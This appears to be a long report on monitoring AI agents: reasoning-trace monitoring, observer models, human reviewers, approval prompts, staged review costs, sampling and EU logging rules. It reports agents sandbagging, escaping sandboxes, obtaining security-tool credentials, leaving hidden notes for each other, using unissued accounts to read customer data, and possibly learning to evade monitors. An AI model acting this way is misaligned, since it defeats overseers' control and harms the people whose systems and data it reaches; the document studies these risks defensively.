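Pachocki calls trace monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment holds up in situations that training didn't cover. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, had already recommended more research on the method while acknowledging that it misses some misbehaviour. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper also asked developers to report on monitorability, and Pachocki co-wrote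 it.

The best argument for making the trace a main safeguard is that few other methods can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, or explain a failure that looks innocent. The trace also gets longer as the model reasons more, so it should reveal most about the difficult work that people find hardest to check. Developers who don't protect the trace now may not be able to restore it later. But Pachocki himself writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on traces is "progressively diminishing", and no rule about graders would stop a more capable model from needing the trace less.

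For Astra's public release, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Having several layers makes sense because if one fails, the others can still protect against harm. OpenAI says Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's.

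However, these two layers are not independent. A lower count could mean that Astra behaves better or that the monitor detects less. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases, it would have to catch only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad, ignoring false alarms. A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting stored data, so the improvement there is probably real, but the count is much weaker evidence about sandbagging.

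OpenAI also uses traces to judge whether a model knows it is being tested, so less informative traces give it less evidence about alignment. The company says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises, and it has promised more detail.

Others would rely mainly on actions and their effects. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on trace monitoring. An agent has to act to cause most kinds of harm, and a database log records a query whether or not the agent mentioned it in its reasoning. OpenAI's own tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even without the trace. This approach is weaker at catching subtle misbehaviour, especially sandbagging, where the agent causes harm by not doing work it could have done. Comparing results on matched tasks can expose a pattern, as it did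 with Astra, but it can't show whether a particular failure was deliberate.

If an organisation can read traces, the evidence favours giving the observer both the trace and the actions, and treating an admission very differently from the lack of one. Suppose one in ten suspicious failures is deliberate, and honest failures never produce an admission. If traces reveal 90% of deliberate failures, a trace with no admission reduces the chance that a failure was deliberate from 10% to about 1%. If they reveal only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. An admission is equally strong evidence in both cases, but a clean trace from a model like Astra is only weak evidence that a failure was honest.

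OpenAI is also studying methods that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. These methods might detect reasoning that does not appear in the trace. Pachocki wants to combine them with trace monitoring, but they are still at the research stage and are not a replacement for it.

### Who can read the trace

Most companies that use agents can't choose freely among these approaches. OpenAI can read its models' full traces and now monitors them wherever Astra uses tools, but a Codex customer receives encrypted reasoning and a short summary. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber exercises. AISI had intended to use such summaries and warned that gaps this large could undermine monitoring.

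Outside testers also need the developer's permission to see a model's reasoning. Apollo Research could see Astra's reasoning traces for two of its three days with the model, but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. It therefore had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested.

Hiding traces from customers protects the traces from one kind of training pressure, but it also leaves customers dependent on the developer's monitoring. If the retailer rents its agent from OpenAI, its own observer has to judge call 143 mainly from the query, the account and the task. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save every token the model generates, including any trace, but it still has to trust that the developer didn't train the model to produce harmless-looking traces.

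## What human reviewers can and cannot check

Observer models pass their most serious alerts to people, who read slowly. One million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The nightly-report transcript, at 300,000 tokens, would take 15 hours to read, about twice as long as the run itself.

Alerts are shorter, but checking them can still require many reviewers. If a company receives 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. Covering weekends as well would take about 29. In the earlier example of an observer with a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers would spend nearly all of that time on harmless sessions.

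Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each produced text as fast as the nightly-report agent, keeping up would take about 60,000 people reading at all times.

### How few cases reach a person

At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action by these agents before it runs. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. If each took an hour to review, 50 transcripts would take one person a little more than a working week.

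Models alone screen out the other 99,950 transcripts. If one in 1,000 of those were serious, about 100 serious cases a week would go unread, twice the number of transcripts that people read. Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that the company publishes only how often the monitors flag them. A later filter can still discard a flagged transcript, so outsiders can't tell how many of the attacks would have reached a human reviewer.

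Searches of old records leave a similarly small fraction for close review. For eleven months, an internal setting at Anthropic switched off both the bioweapons filters and the logging on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search 133 million conversations. The model picked out 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and the company examined 62 closely. It found no clear malicious use, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on how well the model chose the 1,197.

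The first pass was too large for a team of people to do. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes another search, in which one person spending one second on each transcript would have needed more than 15 years without a break.

### Approval prompts

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. A plan describes a whole piece of work, while a permission prompt concerns one command and often appears when the developer is busy with something else. A developer may see hundreds of these prompts in a day.

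Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a commentator's newsletter, summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The newsletter also gives an approval rate of 93%, but Anthropic may have measured it differently from the 97%, so we can't conclude from the two figures that the approval rate rose.

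The same study found that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for signs that the work is going wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent as long as somebody is watching, but nobody is in the nightly-report example, because the engineer has gone home.

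#### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic tested how carefully people read approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

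These figures probably understate how careful people are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic, which ran the study, was also arguing for replacing prompts with auto mode. But even if people rejected dangerous commands several times as often as the study found, they would still approve most of them.

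Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught six that it missed, which would raise the combined total to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise. Asking users to approve every command that auto mode allows would therefore add many prompts and little protection.

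### Code review when output doubles

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague can review before they are merged into the main project. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

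The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
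|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total about tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and little of it went to the additional pull requests.

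The thinner review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are even weaker evidence about misbehaviour, because developers don't undo harmful changes they haven't noticed.

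AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developers, and received about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues found no increase in review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Agents don't explain the whole gap, because the same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools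 were in use.

In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The results didn't support the idea that AI review removes the problem of having too much code to review. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

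### Why reviewers miss things

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues used video to study it in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015). On the ordinary ward, about 99% of the alarms needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

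The observer with 0.9% precision in the earlier base-rate example would give its reviewers a similar share of false alarms. But nurses hear alarms while caring for patients, whereas a full-time reviewer can work through a queue in order of severity. The hospital result probably applies best to on-call engineers, who have to leave other work or get out of bed to answer an alert.

People also rely too much on automated aids, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out when a gauge needed attention. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it.

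This finding applies well to observer models, because a reviewer who receives only flagged transcripts has even less chance of noticing what the observer missed. But it isn't a reason to remove the observer, because a bad action in a long transcript is much harder to find than the correct answer was for the students, who could read it from a gauge. Without any aid, the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

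Attention also declines when people watch for something rare over long periods. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Approval prompts are similarly repetitive and almost never matter, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the same pattern. Investigating a strange transcript is more varied work, so attention may decline less.

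Reviewers with twice as many pull requests and no extra time would write fewer comments on each one even if their attention never lapsed, so none of these effects is needed to explain what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### What people still do better

A person in the retailer's sales department knows that the nightly report contains totals by shop and doesn't need customers' names. An observer can learn this only if someone wrote it down. The same person might also know that the company stopped using the report_admin account two years ago, or that the engineer did ask for a customer count that evening. Such facts can change whether an action looks suspicious. Usage data from Anthropic suggest that agents get better results when the user understands the field, though those users may bring easier or better-defined tasks.

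People can use this knowledge only if the company asks them a specific question. An engineer who sees "Allow this database query?" is likely to approve it quickly. The engineer could make a better judgment if the prompt said, "This query would let the repair agent read customer names using an account it wasn't issued. Does the report need them?" Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with its test results if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system.

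In most cases, people should also decide whether to stop a run, because the decision requires knowing what else depends on the work, who will lose a night's results and whether the company can accept the risk, and someone has to be accountable for it. People make this decision badly when they lack information or authority, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, when they let a run continue after finding that its agents were using the package store to get into the network.

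#### Checking samples of the observer's verdicts

Reviewers can learn a lot about an observer model by reading a small number of the cases it has judged. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Claude Opus 5 to judge coding sessions against written criteria. The researchers first tested the criteria on 100 randomly chosen runs, read some of the cases the model rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set that people had labelled. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue for an innocent explanation of each severe case and decide whether the verdict should stand. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the criteria.

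Reading only flagged cases measures precision. To estimate what the observer misses, people also have to read some of the cases it cleared. If Anthropic's reviewers added 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week from the roughly 99,950 that currently stop at automated review, they would read 2,600 in a year. If none were serious, the true rate among those transcripts would be below about 0.12%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 115 serious cases a week, but the company would have a limit based on evidence. The extra reading would take roughly one more reviewer.

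### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers' verdicts need checking too. In a blind re-review, a second person judges the same case without seeing the first person's decision, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague dismissed an alert is more likely to dismiss it as well.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most alerts are false. Suppose two reviewers each dismiss 90% of alerts and agree on 90% of cases. If they had decided at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

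κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The company should find out why these reviewers disagree before it trusts either of them.

When two reviewers read the same transcripts independently, their results can be used to estimate how many bad ones both missed. If one reviewer finds 12 bad transcripts in a batch, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both overlook the same subtle kind of case, the true total is higher.

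Planted cases avoid that assumption because the company knows the right answer. Airports have long inserted images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands applied the same idea to permission prompts. A company can do this with whole transcripts and record how far each one gets. In this invented example, it plants 100:

| Stage | Planted cases remaining |
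|---|---|
| The observer flags the transcript | 90 |
| Later filters pass it to a person | 60 |
| The person recognises the problem | 45 |
| Someone pauses the run in time | 40 |

A company that published only the first figure would report 90% detection, even though it had stopped just 40% of the incidents. The table also shows that money is better spent on the filters than on the observer, because the filters lose thirty cases and a better observer could catch at most ten more at the first stage.

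With only 20 planted cases, a reviewer who catches 16 could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Planting more cases gives a better estimate, but frequent tests may keep reviewers more alert than usual. The planted cases also have to resemble real ones, and reviewers need to learn quickly that a case was planted so that they don't halt real work.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

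OpenAI's severe alerts page someone at any hour and include breaches of a critical security boundary. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind such an alert unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. Staff can also end the experiment immediately.

Under the rule, on-call staff could not have let the run continue in June, because that alert was true. The rule might also have helped on 19 July. Even if notification had taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI aims for and investigation another 30, responders would have paused the runs by 13:03 UTC, about four and a half hours before they actually began stopping them. This assumes OpenAI would have classed both alerts as severe.

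A person can read about 7,500 words in thirty minutes, or 10,000 tokens, which is 1% of a million-token transcript. Responders therefore have to rely on the passages the observer selects, and often won't be able to rule out a problem. The rule will cause needless stops for that reason alone.

The cost of those stops depends on how many alerts are real. If an alert has a probability p of being real, pausing immediately is worthwhile on average when

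p × L > (1 − p) × C

where L is the harm that the pause would prevent and C is the cost of a needless pause. With a needless pause costing $20,000 and a real incident costing $2 million, pausing makes sense if more than about 1% of alerts are real.

Waiting half an hour can still be the better choice. Suppose a company has 100 severe alerts, of which two are real, and its staff can clear 80 of the 98 false ones within 30 minutes. Waiting avoids 80 needless pauses and saves $1.6 million, so it is worthwhile if the agents in the two real cases each do less than $800,000 of damage in that time. That may be a reasonable risk when an agent is slowly searching a network. But the harness should stop an agent that is about to delete a production database or publish stolen records, and let a person review the action afterwards.

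This calculation also leaves out how false alarms affect later judgments. Staff who stop valuable work night after night because of false alarms will feel pressure to call the next alert false. OpenAI's requirement of a conclusive finding offers some protection against this, and blind re-review of dismissed alerts would show whether staff still apply it.

OpenAI can also make each pause less disruptive. It is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, so that responders don't have to stop everything. If an agent's progress is saved outside its container, staff can resume the run after a false alarm and lose only time. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond within a short time.

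## What monitoring costs and how much it covers

People can read very few transcripts, so observer models do most of the reading, and companies pay for it by the token. The cost depends more on how often the observer rereads a run than on how long the run is.

### The cost of watching one run

An observer that reads the nightly-report transcript once, after the run has finished, reads 300,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole history after each of the 200 calls, it reads about 30 million tokens, and if it reads only the latest ten calls each time, it reads about 2.9 million.

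Prices differ between models and change often, so the table below assumes $2 per million tokens read. It also shows the effect of prompt caching, in which the provider keeps a processed copy of a text and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. The table assumes cached text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| What the observer reads | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
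|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript, once at the end | 300,000 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| The transcript so far, every half-hour | 2.4 million | $4.80 | $1.02 |
| The latest ten calls, after every call | 2.9 million | $5.87 | $5.87 |
| The transcript so far, after every call | 30 million | $60.30 | $6.57 |

The observer's own output costs extra. At $10 per million tokens written, 500 tokens of reasoning after each call would add $1.

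Caching cuts the cost of full rereading by 89%, which makes it only slightly more expensive than the ten-call window. The window gets no discount because its first call changes every time. An operator can avoid this by letting the window grow to 20 calls before dropping the oldest ten. The observer then has at least as much context as before, and the cost falls to about $1.93. These savings depend on how long the provider keeps the cached text. If a single command runs longer than that, the operator pays full price for the history again.

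When the agent logged in at call 143, the ten-call window would have included call 138, in which the agent opened the file containing the password. If the agent had waited until call 148 to log in, call 138 would have dropped out of the window, and the observer would have had no evidence of where the password came from. The window also leaves out the engineer's request. Attaching a 2,000-token copy of the task and rules to every reading would fix that for $0.80, or $0.08 with caching. Slow patterns, such as an agent copying a database a few rows at a time, have no such cheap remedy. Reading the whole transcript can reveal them, but requires a context window of more than 300,000 tokens.

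### The cost of staged review

Most companies can't afford a strong observer on every session. If a cheap check passes suspicious sessions to a stronger model, which passes a few to a person, the expected cost is

C = N × (c₁ + f·c₂ + f·a·h)

where

- N is the number of sessions
- c₁ is the cost of the cheap check on one session
- f is the share of sessions that the cheap check flags
- c₂ is the cost of the stronger model's review of one flagged session
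- a is the share of those reviews that the stronger model passes to a person
- h is the cost of one human review.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day. A small model reads each transcript once for $0.06 and flags 2% of them. A stronger model reviews the flagged sessions for $2 each and passes 5% of them to a person, which makes 100 human reviews a day at $20 each. The average cost is $0.06 + $0.04 + $0.02 = $0.12 a session, or $12,000 a day. Using the stronger model on every session would cost $200,000 a day, excluding human review.

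The flagged share, f, affects two of the three terms. If it rose from 2% to 10%, the daily cost would triple to $36,000 and people would receive 500 cases.

Combined recall is the product of the recall at each stage, as in Claude Code's classifier. If the first stage catches 95% of bad sessions and the second catches 90% of those, 85.5% reach a person. Suppose flagging 10% of sessions instead of 2% raises the first stage's recall to 99%, and so the combined recall to 89.1%. With ten bad sessions a day, the company catches an average of 0.36 more for an extra $24,000, or about $67,000 for each additional one. That might be reasonable if the agent exposes a customer database in a typical bad session, but not if it sends a careless email.

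### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI keeps the first stage's compute low by using activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for worrying patterns. No second model has to read the transcript at this stage. Only a company with access to the model's internals can use probes, so the retailer couldn't use them on a rented agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. This overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. By comparison, in the nightly-report run, a ten-call window would add about 10% to the tokens processed, and full rereading would add about 100%, leaving aside compaction.

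The 20% figure applies only to the part of its research inference that OpenAI monitors. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, misread it as 20% of all OpenAI's research inference. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't disclose how large the monitored part is. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be 10% of the total. The Next Web adds that the figure covers internal research and that OpenAI doesn't pass the cost on to customers. The figure dates from before OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra, so the current overhead may be different.

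Other statements give no figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring customers' sessions in which the model uses tools.

Investigating a failure afterwards can be expensive too. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The low end of that outside estimate is ten times the $400,000 in model credits that METR used for its own analysis.

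### Storage, interruptions and downtime

Storing transcripts costs much less than reading them. The nightly-report transcript would take up about 1.3 megabytes as plain text. At 100,000 such sessions a day, a year of transcripts would take up about 47 terabytes and cost just under $1,000 a month to store, assuming a monthly price of $0.02 per gigabyte. Saving every request in full would take about 100 times as much space, because each request repeats the session so far. Protecting the passwords and personal data in the files will probably cost more than storing them.

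Interruptions can be more of a burden than storing or reading logs. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

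Suppose false alarms stop 1% of the retailer's nightly runs, and each missing report costs $500 in staff time. That averages $5 a run, or about eight times the cost of reading the transcript once. A more accurate observer could therefore save money even if it cost several times as much to run.

Reviewing less often saves computing power but delays the alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company was using by late October. For its most advanced training runs and its employees' use of Codex, a reviewer model checks the agent at the end of each turn and at each compaction, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. On that schedule, the reviewer would check the nightly-report run only twice, after call 120 and at the end, about two hours after the agent read the customer database. OpenAI is moving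 towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work. As the first table shows, rereading the whole transcript every half-hour costs less than reading ten calls after every call, so an operator who can tolerate the delay can give the reviewer more context for less money.

The monitor can also go down. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", also quoted by Mowshowitz, asks whether people would accept a system that stops all agents whenever monitoring fails. A monitor that worked 99.5% of the time would be down for about 44 hours a year, and the company would have to halt its agents for those hours or let them run unwatched. Letting them run is riskier if an agent can cause the outage itself, and in July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security tool's sensors.

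### Sampling

A company can also save money by reviewing only some sessions, but it may then take a long time to discover a rare behaviour. If something happens in one session in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one example in n randomly chosen sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when n is about 30,000. A company that samples 1% of its sessions would have to run 3 million to review that many, which would take 30 days at 100,000 sessions a day. If the observer recognises the behaviour only 85.5% of the time, rather than every time, the company would need about 35,000 reviews and 35 days. The July attack on Hugging Face was over within a week of the agents reaching the internet, so a small random sample is better suited to measuring a persistent problem than to stopping an attack.

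The alternative is risk-based sampling, in which the company directs more of its reviews to sessions that could do more harm. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 daily sessions can reach the internet or use powerful credentials, and eight of the day's ten bad sessions are among them. Suppose also that the company can do 1,000 reviews a day and that every review is correct.

| How the company uses its 1,000 reviews | Bad sessions found per day, on average | What it can estimate |
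|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all sessions | 0.1 | The rate across all sessions |
| Random choice from the risky group only | 1.6 | The rate in the risky group |
| 800 from the risky group, 200 from the rest | 1.3 | Both rates, though the second only roughly |

Risk-based sampling finds 13 to 16 times as many bad sessions here. But if the company reviews only the risky group, it learns nothing about the other 95,000 sessions, including whether it was right to call them safe.

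The mixed sample can give an overall estimate if the company weights its results. Each bad session found in the risky group stands for 6.25 sessions (5,000 / 800), while each one found in the rest stands for 475 (95,000 / 200). A single discovery in the second group would change the daily estimate so much that the company would need weeks of results before relying on it. Weighting also requires knowing each session's chance of being selected. If reviewers pick transcripts that look odd, nobody can calculate an overall rate.

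OpenAI combines the two methods. Its reviewer model receives whatever the activation probes flag, plus a random 5% of the activity they clear. OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the reviewer found three real problems in that 5%, OpenAI could estimate that there were about 60 in everything the probes had cleared.

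### Coverage by workload

Risk-based monitoring depends on knowing which work is risky. Since the July attack, OpenAI has acknowledged that it had no misalignment monitors running in the cyber evaluations where the attack began.

OpenAI's two descriptions of its earlier priorities don't quite match. On 18 August, it wrote that it had focused on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, which it considered the highest-risk work. In its incident report eight days later, it wrote that it had focused on internal coding use rather than research workloads. Reinforcement learning is research work, so it is unclear how much training OpenAI was monitoring.

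In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package store. If monitors covered those runs, they either missed the notes or raised alerts that nobody acted on. It seems more likely that lack of coverage was the problem, as it was in July, because according to the August post, monitoring did not extend to every training run with tools.

Since then, OpenAI has set itself the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools. Its later statements, including OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) from November, show how far it has got:

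| Workload | Before the July attack | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' use of Codex | A main focus of monitoring | All of it, by October |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Some runs; the accounts differ | Required since August for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
| Evaluations with tools | None in the cyber evaluations behind the attack | Required since August for the same models |
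| Other internal use with tools | Not all | All use of Astra since August; all internal deployments of frontier models by November |
| Customers' use | Not stated | All use of Astra with tools since September; most settings for frontier models by November |

In October, OpenAI was monitoring most workloads for models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, but it was monitoring everything with tools only for models at least as capable as Astra. "Most" leaves some doubt about which workloads are not monitored. Less capable models may pose less risk, but they can still use a password they find.

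A coverage percentage can also mislead if it counts all sessions equally. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its sessions with an observer that has a recall of 85.5%. If bad sessions are spread evenly, it catches about 81% of them (0.95 × 0.855). If eight out of ten are in the 5% it doesn't monitor, it catches about 17%. Improving the observer would barely help in the second case.

A retrospective test provides some evidence that the wider coverage works. When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox.

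A real escape in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which normally translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was still under way, so people could intervene. One success can't establish the system's recall, but this escape happened in the kind of research work that OpenAI had monitored only partly before July.

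### Watching everything lightly or risky work heavily

Suppose the company with 100,000 daily sessions has $10,000 a day to spend. It could run a $0.10 check on every session, which catches half of the bad ones, or a $2 review on the 5,000 risky sessions, which catches 90% of the bad ones in that group. If eight of the ten bad sessions are in the risky group, the $2 review catches 7.2 and the $0.10 check catches five. If four are in the risky group, the $2 review catches 3.6 and the $0.10 check still catches five. The $2 review catches more if the risky group contains more than about 56% of the bad sessions.

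The company can't know that share without reviewing some of the other sessions. OpenAI misjudged where its own risks lay, even though it knew far more about its models than most companies know about theirs. This is a strong reason to check every workload with tools at least lightly.

Light monitoring also provides evidence about ordinary behaviour that prepared tests can't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. That result was encouraging, but OpenAI could find the difference only by observing real use.

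One argument for heavy review is that it produces fewer false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the light check would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, compared with about 50 from the heavy review of 5,000 sessions. The light check is also more likely to miss an agent that acts slowly or disguises its purpose. OpenAI relies more on monitoring and sandboxes during training, when there is less evidence that a model is aligned, than after release.

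Heavy monitoring during training could also teach a model to evade monitoring. If a monitor stops an agent in a training run and the training continues without that attempt, the attempts that the monitor misses would still shape the model. Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI about this situation, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied in August that the company was trying to be careful but still had many details to work out. OpenAI returned to the problem in its October post. Until outsiders can check its solution, the safest way to use monitoring during training is to alert people to investigate, without affecting the model's scores.

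OpenAI's current system uses both approaches. It sends the most advanced training runs and internal Codex sessions straight to the reviewer model, and starts other monitored work with the cheaper probes. In the staged-review formula, the first group has c₁ = 0 and f = 1, so OpenAI pays for the stronger review every time.

The retailer could do something similar at a much smaller scale, but it would probably have put the nightly-report run in the low-risk group, because the task was to repair a sales report and nobody expected the agent to open the customer database. If the retailer reviewed only high-risk runs, it would have missed call 143. The comparison of account names would have caught the call, and it costs almost nothing to apply to every run.

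## Legal duties to keep records and the role of outside auditors

The retailer would probably have treated the nightly-report run as low-risk. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only from systems it defines as high-risk, and repairing a sales report isn't a high-risk use. The same agent could come under the logging rules if the retailer used it for a different task.

### What the AI Act requires

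The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must include events that help with any of three purposes:

- identifying situations where the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially
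- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which fields to log from the three purposes. Suppose an agent that screens job applicants opens a file of medical records. That event is clearly relevant to fundamental rights, but Article 12 doesn't specify whether the log must include the exact query, the rows returned or the account used. A provider might argue that an entry reading "database query, succeeded" is enough, although an investigator could do very little with it.

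Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Each company is responsible only for the logs it controls. A company that rents an agent controls its own harness log, but the readable reasoning trace may exist only on the model developer's servers. Six months may also be too short for attacks that work through an agent's memory.

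These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

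### Which agents count as high-risk

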